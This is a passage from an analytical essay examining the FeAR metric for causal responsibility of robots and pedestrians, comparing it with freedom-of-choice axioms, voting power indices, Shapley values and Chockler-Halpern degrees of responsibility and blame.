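FeAR also gives every option the same weight, as if all were equally likely. In the simplest case, its count of options equals a probability, even if the metric is read as only counting options and not predicting behaviour.

If the acting agent only removes options from the affected agent, FeAR is the number of removed actions divided by the number of actions feasible under the baseline. This fraction equals the probability that the acting agent removed the action the affected agent would have taken, provided that the affected agent was equally likely to take each baseline-feasible action.

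In the lane example with "stay" as the norm, agent 1's FeAR of 0.17 is the chance that agent 2, choosing at random, would have picked the blocked move to the left. Agent 2 made that move in the version where the agents collide.

The figure can be further off when the actions' likelihoods are more unequal. In an invented example, a pedestrian would have had ten feasible actions and a robot removed three, so FeAR is 0.3. Suppose no action is more than three times as likely as any other. The true probability that the pedestrian would have chosen a removed action is highest if each removed action is three times as likely as each of the rest. The removed actions then have a total weight of 9 against 7 for the others, so the probability is 9/16, or 0.56. The probability is lowest if each removed action is a third as likely as each of the rest. The weights are then 3 against 21, so the probability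 is 3/24, or 0.125.

In general, if f is the fraction of actions removed and r is the largest ratio between the likelihoods of any two actions, then:

f / (f + r(1 − f)) ≤ true probability ≤ rf / (rf + 1 − f)

For a FeAR of 0.3 this gives the following ranges:

| Most likely action compared with least likely | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.30 | 0.30 |
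| 2 times as likely | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 3 times as likely | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| 10 times as likely | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 100 times as likely | 0.004 | 0.98 |

Walking on at the same pace is surely more than ten times as likely as a full-strength leap sideways, so for people in a corridor, a FeAR of 0.3 puts almost no limits on the probability that the robot took away the action they would have chosen. We can sometimes guess whether FeAR is lower or higher than that probability. Most of the options the robot took from the pedestrian in the corridor were gentle accelerations, which are probably the ones people use most. The probability that the robot took away the action she would have chosen is therefore likely above 0.3, perhaps well above.

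The two ends of the scale don't have this problem. Whatever the weights, the probability is zero if the acting agent removed nothing and one if it removed everything.

Rankings are more reliable than values when the gap is large. Suppose one agent removes three of a pedestrian's options and another removes one different option. The order is wrong only if that one option is more than three times as likely as the average of the three. If one agent removes everything the other does and more, no set of weights can reverse the order. Small gaps mean very little, because if one agent removes 30 options and another removes 28 different ones, the order reverses if the 28 are, on average, about 7 percent more likely than the 30.

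In one of the 2025 scenes, one agent comes up behind agent 2 and another cuts across in front. The agent behind has a FeAR value of 0.2 on agent 2 and the agent in front has 0.1, and George and colleagues conclude that the agent behind has more causal responsibility. By the formula, the agent behind removed roughly twice as many of agent 2's options. It mostly makes braking dangerous, while the agent in front makes speeding up dangerous. If each blocked way of speeding up was on average more than about twice as likely as each blocked way of braking, which is quite possible for a driver in a hurry, the agent in front would be more likely to have changed what agent 2 did.

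FeAR no longer corresponds to a probability when the acting agent adds options as well as removing them, because it measures only the net change. If a robot blocks three ways for a pedestrian to pass on the left and opens three on the right, its FeAR is zero, even if she was heading for a door on the left and the robot disrupted her plan.

### What counts as one option

Equal weights also require a list of options, which can be drawn up in more than one way. If agents on the grid could move at most two cells instead of four, agent 2 in the lane example would have four options under the "stay" norm instead of six, because the two fastest moves to the right, which nobody made, would drop out. Agent 1's move to the right would still block one of the four, but its FeAR would be 0.25 instead of 0.17, although nothing else in the scene would be different.

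The continuous version makes the choice harder to see, because it gives equal weight to every cell in the rectangle of sizes and directions. Suppose all accelerations up to the maximum would have been feasible, and the acting agent removes those up to half the maximum, in all directions. The removed accelerations fill half the rectangle, so FeAR is 0.5.

But we could also draw each acceleration as an arrow from a central point, with its length showing the size. The possible accelerations then fill a disc, and the removed ones fill a smaller disc with half the radius. The smaller disc has a quarter of the area, so a measure based on area gives 0.25. If the acting agent removes the accelerations above half the maximum instead, the rectangle again gives 0.5 and the disc gives 0.75. (George and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from the way they divide the range.)

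An agent with constant acceleration *a* for a time T ends up ½aT² away from where it would have been without accelerating. Ignoring collisions, the disc of accelerations is therefore a scaled copy of the region of floor where the agent could end up. The area measure gives the share of that region the agent can no longer reach, while the rectangle gives a share of the possible settings of two parameters.

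The direction of a very gentle push barely affects the result, and at zero acceleration it makes no difference. Yet if the direction dial has 36 divisions, the lowest band of the rectangle still has 36 cells, and each counts as much as a cell at full acceleration. Per unit of area, an acceleration of a tenth of the maximum therefore gets ten times the weight of the maximum. Since the robot in the corridor mostly removed gentle accelerations, its value of 0.3 would probably be lower if we measured by area.

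Gentle accelerations may deserve extra weight because people use them more often, but that is a claim about behaviour. If it is the reason for choosing these coordinates, the choice of axes builds a rough behavioural model into the metric. George and colleagues present the even division as a way to compute the size of the option space, not as a judgment about which options matter. They also say that other descriptions of an action are possible, such as an acceleration that changes steadily during the window. Each description would have its own set of equal weights. So "all actions are equally likely" has no definite meaning for a continuous range until someone picks the coordinates.

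### Counting options as a measure of freedom

Economists have argued about counting options for decades, because they want to compare how much freedom different people have. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave the argument its sharpest form. They proposed three plausible axioms and proved that anyone who accepts them must rank sets of options by the number of options. The axioms are:

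1. If two people each have only one option, they have the same freedom, whatever the options are.
2. Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

The proof starts with single options. By the first axiom, {stop} gives as much freedom as {walk on}. By the third axiom, adding "turn left" to both keeps them equal, so {stop, turn left} gives as much freedom as {walk on, turn left}. Repeating such swaps shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom. By the second axiom, two options give more freedom than one, and the third axiom extends this to larger sets, so a larger set always gives more freedom than a smaller one.

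This is good support for FeAR's way of counting if the axioms are right, but the third is doubtful. By the first axiom, a traveller who can only take a train and one who can only take a blue car are equally free. If both are then offered a red car, they should still be equally free by the third axiom, but the first traveller can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can only choose the colour of the car. Most people would say the first traveller has more freedom.

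Acceleration cells are like red and blue cars in that neighbouring cells are almost the same action, and an analyst can create more of them by dividing the range more finely. Finer division does no harm if it is even, because N and B grow together. Problems arise where near-identical actions cluster, as they do around zero acceleration.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared counting options with a criterion based on the range they cover, and looked for ways to resolve conflicts between the two. For example, one robot in a corridor might leave a pedestrian ten slightly different ways to slow down, while another leaves her four options: to stop, to walk on, or to pass on either side. Counting favours the first robot, but range favours the second, which seems the better answer. FeAR cannot take range into account, although an analyst could compare the options by where they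 lead.

When options are continuous, the axioms no longer determine a single ranking. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) studied sets containing infinitely many combinations of goods and showed that different sets of axioms lead to different types of ranking. Their result isn't about pedestrian movement, but it gives no reason to expect a single natural way to measure a range of accelerations.

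FeAR also needs more than a ranking, but the 1990 result shows only when one set gives more freedom than another, not how much more. Going from ten options to seven is a loss of 30 percent if we count them, but about 15 percent if we use the logarithm of the number of options, as information theorists often do. Both methods put the sets in the same order, so the axioms don't determine which one to use.

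Another alternative is to use information about what people want. *Freedom* (Ryan, 2012) mentions rankings that include indirect utility, the value to a person of the best option in a set. By that standard, a robot that blocks every path except the pedestrian's favourite leaves her no worse off. This avoids the problem of near-identical options, since a second red car hardly improves on the first. But it requires a model of her preferences, which comes close to the kind of model that FeAR is meant to avoid.

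### The same dispute about voting power

Political scientists have had a similar argument about voting. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power as the probability that their vote decides the result if everyone independently chooses between two parties by tossing a fair coin. Some people define power without mentioning probability, by counting the combinations of other people's votes in which one more vote would be decisive. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) points out that this count is proportional to the coin-toss probability. The count appears to involve no theory of voters, but it matches a theory in which every combination of votes is equally likely, just as FeAR matches a pedestrian who moves at random. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* similarly argues that such indices look like mathematical definitions but "ultimately depend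 on statistical models of voting".

Researchers can check the assumption's consequences in voting. If votes were coin tosses, the chance that one vote is decisive in a district of n voters would fall in proportion to 1/√n. Gelman and colleagues tested this on elections in the United States and Europe and found that the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, because large elections are close less often than they would be under that assumption.

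This difference can reverse a recommendation. Suppose one state has a hundred times as many voters as another and a hundred times as many electoral votes. Under the coin-toss model, a voter in the large state is ten times less likely to decide the state's result, but the state's weight is a hundred times greater, so the voter has ten times as much power. This is why some researchers wanted weights proportional to the square root of the population. If the chance of deciding the state's result instead falls in proportion to 1/n, it is a hundred times smaller in the large state, and the two voters have equal power. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are basically fair and that the square-root rule would be unfair to people in large states.

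Defenders of the indices reply that they measure the power a set of rules gives people, however they use it. Someone designing a constitution may want to ignore how today's voters behave, because the rules will outlast them. An experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives this reply some support. Participants bargained in supervised online chat rooms, which were meant to remove political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the measured power of blocks of votes, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. The experiment shows that an index can capture the power in the rules when little else affects the outcome. It doesn't answer the objection of Gelman and colleagues, which concerns real elections, where many other forces are present.

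Some results don't depend on the dispute. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 electoral votes. Any two of the three larger districts have a majority, so the smallest district's two votes can never matter, however people vote. But the claim that each larger district is decisive half the time holds only if votes are modelled as coin tosses. Likewise, FeAR's zeros and ones are the same for any choice of positive weights, and only the values in between depend on that choice (again leaving aside agents that add options).

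The defenders' reply suits FeAR when the question is about rules or designs. For example, a hospital comparing two sets of movement rules for its delivery robots may want to know how much room each would leave people, whatever their habits. The reply suits FeAR much less when the question is whether a particular robot changed a particular pedestrian's path on a particular occasion, because what that pedestrian was likely to do is relevant.

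The best argument for ignoring habits and weighting options equally may be a moral one. If a parked robot blocks a wheelchair ramp that one visitor in two hundred uses, weighting options by how often people take them would count almost nothing as lost. Most of us would object that people are entitled to the ramp however rarely they use it. But this argument makes equal weighting a norm about what people are owed, and that norm would need its own defence, because few people would say that a pedestrian has as strong a claim to leap suddenly sideways as to walk straight on.

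### Options that a particular agent has

The list of options can include some that the person could not have taken. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) examines this problem in standard formal models of causation, which let an analyst set almost any variable to any value. In one example, aborting would prevent a bad outcome, but the alarm gives the human operator too little time to respond, and the outcome occurs. If the analyst sets "the human aborts" to true, the outcome disappears from the model, which wrongly suggests that the operator could have prevented it. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the analysis should turn to whatever made the time so short, such as the speed of the automation or a slow interface.

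They propose that an alternative is available to an agent only if the agent could have carried it out, step by step. Each step has to meet several conditions:

- The agent controls the thing that the step changes.
- The agent has the resources the step needs, such as time, money or a permission.
- Any further rules or constraints allow the step, judged by what the agent can observe at that moment.

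If every step is free and always allowed, the definition reduces to the standard one, limited to what the agent controls. FeAR assumes something close to this special case, since every agent can use the full range of accelerations at any time. The 2023 paper also assumes perfect information, so the pedestrian knows about every gap she could step into, including those behind her.

The effect on the numbers can be large. In the invented example where a robot removes three of ten options, the pedestrian might use a walking frame and be able to manage only five of the ten. If all three removed options are among those five, the robot has taken 3 of 5 and the value is 0.6. The value is zero if she couldn't have used any of the three. An option that someone can't use should have a weight of zero, and setting a limit on the ratio between likelihoods doesn't cover that case.

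An analyst can add facts about ability, such as a top walking speed, without a behavioural model. It is less clear whether attention counts as ability or behaviour. A pedestrian looking at her phone may not see the gap on her left. One analyst could say the gap wasn't available to her, and another that it was available but she was unlikely to take it. To decide, they would need to know where people look and how quickly they react. For a person nobody interviewed, they would have to estimate this from data on how people usually behave.

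The same condition applies to the acting agent, and this is where the FeAR papers are most open to criticism. The formula compares what an agent did with its baseline action, so the baseline should be something the agent could have done. On the grid it always is, because agents have no momentum and can always stay where they are. But a loaded delivery robot at full speed can't stop within half a second. If the norm is "stay", FeAR assigns the robot responsibility for every option it removed by continuing to roll, although it couldn't have stopped in that time. The choice that mattered came earlier, when the robot picked up speed or somebody decided how much it should carry.

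## Who is responsible when several agents cause an outcome together?

FeAR fails to assign responsibility when two agents block the same options. In one of the twelve scenes that George and colleagues made up in 2025, agent 2 stands still while agents 1 and 3 accelerate towards it from opposite sides. They leave agent 2 no feasible action, yet each has a FeAR of zero on agent 2.

To score agent 1, we replace its action with its baseline and keep what agent 3 actually did. Agent 3 still hits agent 2, so agent 2 has no options in the imagined scene either, and agent 1 seems to have taken no options away. The same happens when we score agent 3. This is called overdetermination, where several agents each do enough to cause an outcome, so changing only one agent's action doesn't change the outcome. The standard example is two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment.

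Accepting the zeros would mean that nobody is responsible for something that two agents plainly did together. If agents 1 and 3 are cars, each driver can defend a score of zero by truthfully saying that staying put would not have saved agent 2, but that excuse depends on what the other driver did.

In 2026 George and colleagues called this a causal responsibility gap, in which a group has causal responsibility but no member has any on its own. Holding everyone in the scene responsible would create the opposite problem, a responsibility glut. On the diagonal of the FeAR table, agent 2's value for its own trajectory is zero, which shows that something is wrong but not which of the other agents caused it.

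The problem also arises for agents that still have a way out. Individual FeAR counts only the options that an agent alone blocks, so an option that two agents both block counts toward neither score. A third agent can also raise an agent's value. In an intersection example from 2023, George and colleagues had agent 1 drive up behind agent 2 while agent 3 crossed in front. Agent 1's FeAR on agent 2 was 0.7. When agent 3 stayed put instead, the value fell to 0.4, although agent 1 made the same move. Other agents can therefore inflate an agent's value by blocking different options or reduce it to zero by blocking the same ones.

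### Replacing a whole group

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to replace several actions at once. Let G be any group that doesn't include the affected agent j. N is still the number of feasible actions j really has. B_G is the number j would have had if every member of G had taken its baseline action and everyone else had acted as they did. Then:

FeAR of G on j = (B_G − N) / (B_G + ε)

Suppose the trapped agent would have had nine feasible actions if both of the others had followed their baselines. The group then gets (9 − 0)/9 = 1, which means complete responsibility. (The paper doesn't clip group values, so a very courteous group can score below −1.)

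In an invented example of how the values build up, three robots, A, B and C, are near a pedestrian who has five options left. A alone blocks two other options. B and C each block the same three further options, so she gets those back only if both robots follow their baselines.

| Robots set to their baselines | Her options | FeAR of that group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.29 |
| B alone, or C alone | 5 | 0 |
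| A and B, or A and C | 7 | 0.29 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.38 |
| All three | 10 | 0.50 |

Individual FeAR would name only A, and three of the five options she lost would not show up in anyone's score.

George and colleagues distinguish four kinds of assertive influence:

- Solo influence: the agent's individual FeAR is positive, like robot A's.
- Coupled influence: each member of a group has an individual FeAR of zero, but the group's value is positive, as with B and C.
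- Mediated influence: the agent's individual FeAR is zero, but adding it to a group that already has a positive value raises that value.
- Mediated coupled influence: several agents would each add nothing to another group's value by joining it alone, but they raise it if they join together.

(The printed condition for the last kind compares each newcomer's individual FeAR with the group's value. That doesn't fit the paper's own example, so it is probably a slip.)

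In the example of mediated influence, three agents are heading towards each other. Agent 1 alone takes one option from agent 2, agent 3 alone takes none, and together they take two. Agents 1 and 3 both block the second option directly, although the term "mediated" suggests that agent 3 acts through agent 1.

### Sorting the agents into tiers

With many agents there are many groups, and most of them are uninteresting. The paper therefore gives an algorithm that looks for the smallest groups that matter and ranks their members:

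1. Leave out every agent whose individual FeAR on the affected agent is negative.
2. Test the remaining agents one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. If a group has a positive FeAR, put its members in the first tier and take them off the list.
3. Set everyone in the first tier to their baselines and go through the rest of the list in the same way. Agents that raise the value further form the second tier.
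4. Carry on until a round finds nobody.

The algorithm excludes bystanders by starting with small groups. By the definition above, robots B and C also form a coupled group with a fourth robot at the far end of the building, since each robot's individual value is zero and their joint value is positive. But the algorithm finds B and C first, and the distant robot adds nothing to their joint value.

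In one of the paper's illustrations, agent 1 is the affected agent. The first round finds agent 6 alone and then agents 2 and 3 as a pair, so these three form the first tier. With those three at their baselines, agent 4 frees further options and forms the second tier. With all four at their baselines, agents 5 and 7 free more, but only as a pair, and they form the third tier.

The algorithm's first step, discarding courteous agents, can go wrong because an agent may be courteous on its own but assertive when assessed together with another. Suppose a pedestrian has ten options. One robot opened three of these by moving off, but it also blocks five others that a second robot blocks too. If only the first robot followed its baseline, she would have seven options, and if only the second did, she would still have ten. If both did, she would have twelve, so the pair has a FeAR of 0.17. The algorithm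 discards the first robot as courteous, then tests the second alone and finds that it removes no options. It therefore misses the pair's joint effect, which is the kind of gap it was meant to fill.

It also has trouble with an agent that has no options left. When N is zero, every group that would free at least one option has a value of 1, apart from the tiny effect of ε. If two robots trap a pedestrian and a third makes matters worse, the third can hardly raise the value, and rounding the results would hide the increase. Comparing the counts B_G instead of the ratios would solve this.

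### A robot among seven pedestrians

The paper's main case is a robot that cuts across a stream of seven pedestrians and crashes into four of them, numbers 2, 3, 4 and 7. Under individual FeAR, the robot is assertive towards pedestrians 3, 4 and 6, but its value is zero for pedestrians 2 and 7, both of whom it hits. In both cases, another pedestrian is blocking the same options as the robot.

Under group FeAR, the robot is assertive towards all seven pedestrians. It has solo influence on pedestrians 3, 4 and 6, coupled influence with pedestrian 7 on pedestrians 1 and 2, and coupled influence with pedestrian 2 on pedestrians 7 and 8. Under individual FeAR, no agent was assertive towards pedestrian 1 or 8.

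Group FeAR can never find fewer assertive agents than individual FeAR does, so finding more isn't evidence that the additional agents are correctly identified. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which is "stay" for everyone. Pedestrian 7 counts as assertive because he was walking. If his baseline had been to walk as he did, setting him to it would change nothing, and he would still block pedestrian 1's options. The group FeAR value of the robot and pedestrian 7 on pedestrian 1 would then be zero. Group FeAR therefore captures shared responsibility for a blocked option only when all the agents blocking it depart from their baselines. If one of them follows its baseline, the others get no responsibility for that option, however badly they behave.

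### Dividing a group's effect among its members

Tiers rank agents but don't measure how much responsibility each one has. The usual way to assign amounts is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, we add the agents to a group one at a time, record how much each one raises the group's FeAR when it joins, and average each agent's increases over all possible joining orders.

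The three robots can join the group in six different orders. Robot A adds 0.286 if it joins first or second and 0.125 if it joins last, which averages 0.232. Robot B adds 0.375 if only C has joined before it, 0.214 if both others have, and nothing otherwise. B averages 0.134, and so does C. The three shares add up to 0.5, the value of the whole group.

The tiers rank all three robots equally, but A has the highest Shapley value. If B and C had jointly blocked eight options instead of three, each would have scored slightly higher than A. The order also varies in the paper's robot case, where the coupled agents rank above the solo one when the robot is the affected agent and below it when pedestrian 2 or 7 is.

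George and colleagues compare the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of agents in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order:

| Affected agent | Individual FeAR and tiers | Individual FeAR and Shapley | Tiers and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian 2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Pedestrian 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
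| Pedestrian 4 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Robot (agent 5) | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Pedestrian 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian 7 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Pedestrian 8 | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |

(A sentence in the paper puts all the values for tiers and Shapley below 0.9, which is a misprint.)

Tiers and Shapley values agree closely, so the tiers seem a good shortcut to the Shapley ranking. This agreement is little evidence that either ranking is correct, because both come from the same group FeAR values. Part of the agreement comes from uninvolved agents, which both methods put last.

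Shapley values can give each agent a smaller share of responsibility just because more agents took part. In the case that opened this section, Agents 1 and 3 get half each, which seems fair. If ten robots close in on someone and any one of them would have sufficed, each gets a tenth, so a company could lower each robot's score by sending more robots. Courts don't halve a murder charge because there were two gunmen. A Shapley share is a reasonable way to split a repair bill, and the paper suggests using it to distribute penalties, but it doesn't measure how badly each agent behaved.

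### Group effects in simulated crowds

To find out how common group effects are, George and colleagues applied both metrics to their simulations of eight agents at an intersection. "Aggressive" agents started in random places and crossed hard. "Directed" agents started on the left, crossed gently, then slowed down. "Random" agents started in the same places as the directed ones and moved in any direction. Each style had 250 cases, from 50 runs of five iterations.

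For each affected agent, the researchers counted how many more agents were assertive under group FeAR than under individual FeAR. The difference was largest in the aggressive runs and smallest in the random ones. It shrank as the other agents got further away, and at long distances it persisted only in the aggressive runs.

These patterns make sense, since agents who move fast through the same space will often block the same cells. But the aggressive runs also use different starting positions from the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of style from the effect of position. Directed and random agents start in the same places, so only the comparison between them isolates the effect of how agents move. All the agents followed scripted or random policies and didn't react to each other, whereas real pedestrians step aside. The simulations therefore show that group effects can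 be common under this metric, but not how common they are in a station or on a pavement.

The paper also proposes that the spread of Kendall's tau could indicate emergence, meaning patterns in a crowd that its individual members don't show. These runs can't really test that idea because the agents never responded to each other.

### How many changes before one agent matters?

Other measures deal with overdetermination without any probabilities. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a vote. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote makes no difference, so a simple comparison finds no voter to be a cause. They count someone as a cause if the outcome would depend on that person after some other changes, and they define the degree of responsibility as

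1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch, which makes the count 6–5, and then the remaining vote decides the result. Each voter's degree is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 vote no other change is needed, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 vote the degree is 1/501.

Agents 1 and 3 in the opening example would each get 1/2, because one other change is enough to make either of them decisive. That matches their Shapley shares, but degrees of responsibility don't generally add up to one. They add up to 11/6 for the eleven voters and to 6 for the six.

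The two approaches give different results when some agents matter to more groups than others do. Suppose one robot blocks a corridor and two more each block one of the two exits beyond it. A pedestrian can get out only if the first robot and at least one of the others move. Each robot needs one other robot to move before it becomes decisive, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the robot in the corridor and 1/6 for each of the others. Baier, Funke and Majumdar make this comparison in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, using an abstract game with the same structure. They prefer the Shapley value because it takes account of every group an agent belongs to. That seems right here, because the pedestrian can't get out unless the first robot moves.

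In Chockler and Halpern's version of the Suzy and Billy example, both throw with perfect aim and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is zero. Chockler and Halpern get this result by using a model with separate variables for whether each rock hits, and by holding fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. Baier and colleagues object that the rock's failure to hit is not anyone's decision. If two assassins shoot at the same person without knowing of each other, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. Baier and colleagues replace only the agents' own choices, as FeAR does, so Suzy and Billy are equally responsible. An investigator will prefer Chockler and Halpern's answer for finding out whose car did the damage, and Baier and colleagues' answer for identifying dangerous conduct.

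Unlike FeAR, a degree of responsibility needs a definite outcome, such as a win or a broken bottle.

### Which group could have prevented it?

The strategic accounts ask about ability. Baier and colleagues describe an interaction as a game, which specifies who can act when, what each player knows at that point, and how each course of play ends. They then define three kinds of responsibility for a group. In each case they count only groups with no unnecessary members:

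- A group has forward responsibility if it has a joint plan that prevents the outcome whatever the others do.
- It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in what actually happened, it still had such a plan and knew enough to carry it out.
- It has causal backward responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome given how the others were in fact disposed to act.

A player's own share is again a Shapley value. A group counts as 1 if it contains a responsible group and as 0 otherwise.

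In one example, three people are hurt in a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each bystander can save one victim, and the outcome in question is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can prevent this, so each has a forward share of 1/4. If the first and third help and the others don't, the fourth bystander has the whole strategic backward share, because she arrived last and knew she could save the remaining victim. The second has none, because she couldn't be sure that anyone after her would help.

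Nothing so far has required predicting anyone's behaviour, but an analyst who applies the causal version to real people needs a behavioural model, even though that version contains no probabilities. Suppose only the first bystander helps. If the other three would never have helped, each of them gets a share of 1/3. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third gets 2/3 and the second and fourth get 1/6 each. The recorded actions are the same in both cases. The shares differ only because of what the fourth bystander would have done in a situation that never arose, which is part of her policy and isn't in the record.

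In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) build a game out of a causal model. They prove that a group's choice of actions is a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent that outcome, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Baier and colleagues had shown something similar only for the simplest kind of cause, where the outcome would not have happened without the choice.

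Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car controlled jointly by a human driver and a driving assistant. A detector signals an obstacle, the driver is distracted, and the assistant brakes in time. The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are both causes of the car avoiding a collision, because it would have driven on if either had been missing. But this conclusion relies on an equation stating that the driver brakes for an obstacle if and only if he is paying attention. An engineer can read the assistant's equation from its program, though the driver's equation is a guess about a person, so using the theorem still requires a model of him.

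Forward responsibility doesn't require such guesses, and it rarely leaves no one responsible. In the scheme of Baier and colleagues, all players have a share of zero only if the outcome is impossible or they couldn't prevent it even by acting together.

### Replacing what agents did with the safest action

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply Shapley values to crashes. Where FeAR replaces an agent's action with the one a norm prescribes, they replace it with the safest one available. Their method takes a recorded path that ended in a crash and works through it stage by stage:

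1. Start from the positions the agents really had at that stage.
2. Choose a group. Its members take whichever actions make a crash least likely, while everyone else repeats their recorded actions.
3. From the next stage onwards, assume that all agents act as safely as possible.
4. Calculate the probability of a crash.
5. Add up these probabilities over all stages, do the same for every group, and use the Shapley value to divide the reduction in risk. Scale the shares so that they add up to one.

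The probabilities describe where a vehicle ends up after a given action, not which action a driver is likely to choose. The method therefore needs no behavioural model in the sense used here. In the experiments, every vehicle moves exactly as intended, so these probabilities are all zero or one.

Niu and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to recreate three types of crash from US accident records. In the first, a car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside. The car that hits the pedestrian gets a responsibility score of 1 and the other car gets 0. In the third, a car leaves a petrol station and collides with a truck on the highway. The merging car gets 1 and the truck gets 0.

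In the second crash, a car makes a U-turn and collides with a motorcycle coming the other way. The car and the motorcycle get 0.5 each, because either could have avoided the crash by stopping. A third vehicle gets 0. Most people would surely attribute more of this crash to the U-turn. If the baseline were to keep one's speed and direction, a motorcyclist who rode on would have a FeAR of zero on the car. Comparing with the safest action means the analyst doesn't have to choose a norm, but it also gives a rider with every right to carry on the same responsibility as the driver who cut across. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out law and convention.

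The assumption that everyone acts safely from the next stage on also means that a danger adds nothing to the crash probability if perfect driving could still have undone it. A driver who speeds for a minute and then crashes gets a score only for the final moments, when the crash could no longer be avoided.

### Too many groups and too many alternatives

Considering groups takes a lot of computation, because each agent can be in or out of a group, so each extra agent doubles the number of groups. With seven others around an affected agent there are 127 groups to test, with twenty about a million, and with thirty over a billion. In the CARLA experiments, the two crashes with two vehicles took 3 and 1.6 seconds to score, while the one with three vehicles took 88 seconds. Much of the increase comes from the growing number of joint positions and actions, which the method of Niu and colleagues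 must also work through.

The tiering algorithm saves some of this work by discarding courteous agents and removing others from the list as it finds them. But it stops only after a round in which no group adds anything, and that round tests every group of agents still on the list. It is therefore slowest when there are many agents who have nothing to do with the outcome. If agents only take options away, one test of everyone still on the list would be enough, because if setting them all to their baselines together frees nothing, doing so for a smaller group can't free anything either.

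Niu and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The first considers only nearby agents, and they prove that its error is small if influence fades quickly with distance, which is plausible for cars a few streets apart. The second drops every agent who could not have reduced the risk by changing its own action alone. When two cars each suffice to cause a crash, neither could have reduced the risk alone, so the shortcut drops both and leaves nobody to hold responsible, which is the same failure as in individual FeAR.

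Measures based on ability also treat far-fetched alternatives the same as ordinary ones. Chockler and Halpern let an analyst exclude unreasonable settings, such as one in which Billy throws perfectly and still misses, but every change among the remaining settings counts equally. A voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 whether the other voters wavered until the last minute or had supported the same party all their lives.

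The strategic accounts go further, because they assume that a group can follow any joint plan and that its members can share what they know. Two hundred strangers in a packed station could prevent a crush if they all stepped back at the same moment, so as a group they had the ability to prevent it, though nobody would expect them to do so. If ten delivery robots run under one control system, the system can move them all at once, so their joint ability is a fair measure of what its operator could have done. Group FeAR assumes less, because it compares each agent's action with a single baseline action rather than with the best possible joint plan. But it still replaces several actions at once, and it gives the same value whether or not the agents could have coordinated.

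## What does a behavioural model add to a responsibility measure?

A behavioural model lets a measure distinguish between cases with identical actions, which FeAR can't do. If a robot blocks the left side of a corridor, its FeAR on a pedestrian is the same whether she was almost certain to go left or almost certain to go right. Other measures draw on an agent's beliefs, known policies, records of how people use a machine, or recordings of traffic. They can be used to answer questions that option counting can't, but the questions differ between measures, and so does the meaning of a high score.

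### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern define depends on how many other changes would make an agent decisive, and it assumes that we know all the relevant facts. Their degree of blame instead uses what the agent believed just before acting. The input is a list of situations the agent considered possible, with a probability for each. We work out the action's degree of responsibility in each situation and take the weighted average:

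degree of blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each man thought every rifle equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because he believed he had a one in ten chance of being fully responsible.

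Option counting would hold only the marksman with the live bullet responsible, since a blank takes away none of the prisoner's options. This correctly identifies who killed the prisoner, but ignores that the other nine marksmen took the same risk of killing him. The marksman who fired the fatal shot is fully responsible for the death, yet his degree of blame is 0 if he felt certain that he had a blank.

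The marksmen's probabilities concern rifles and not behaviour, since each man knows that all ten will shoot. Beliefs about behaviour matter when Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and doesn't know what Billy will do. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, she considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- Their rocks hit the bottle together, so it is 1/2.
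- Her rock arrives just before his, so it is again 1/2.
- Billy doesn't throw, so it is 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 1/2. (If we allowed imagined cases in which Billy's perfect throw misses, the third value would be 1 and the average would be 5/8.) If she had been sure that the bottle was whole and that Billy wouldn't throw, her degree of blame would have been 1.

So Suzy's blame falls if she expects Billy to break the bottle anyway. This is slightly uncomfortable, because a robot would get less blame for blocking a pedestrian if it expected a second robot to block her too than if it expected to be the only one in the way. Agents would then be rewarded for expecting others to behave badly.

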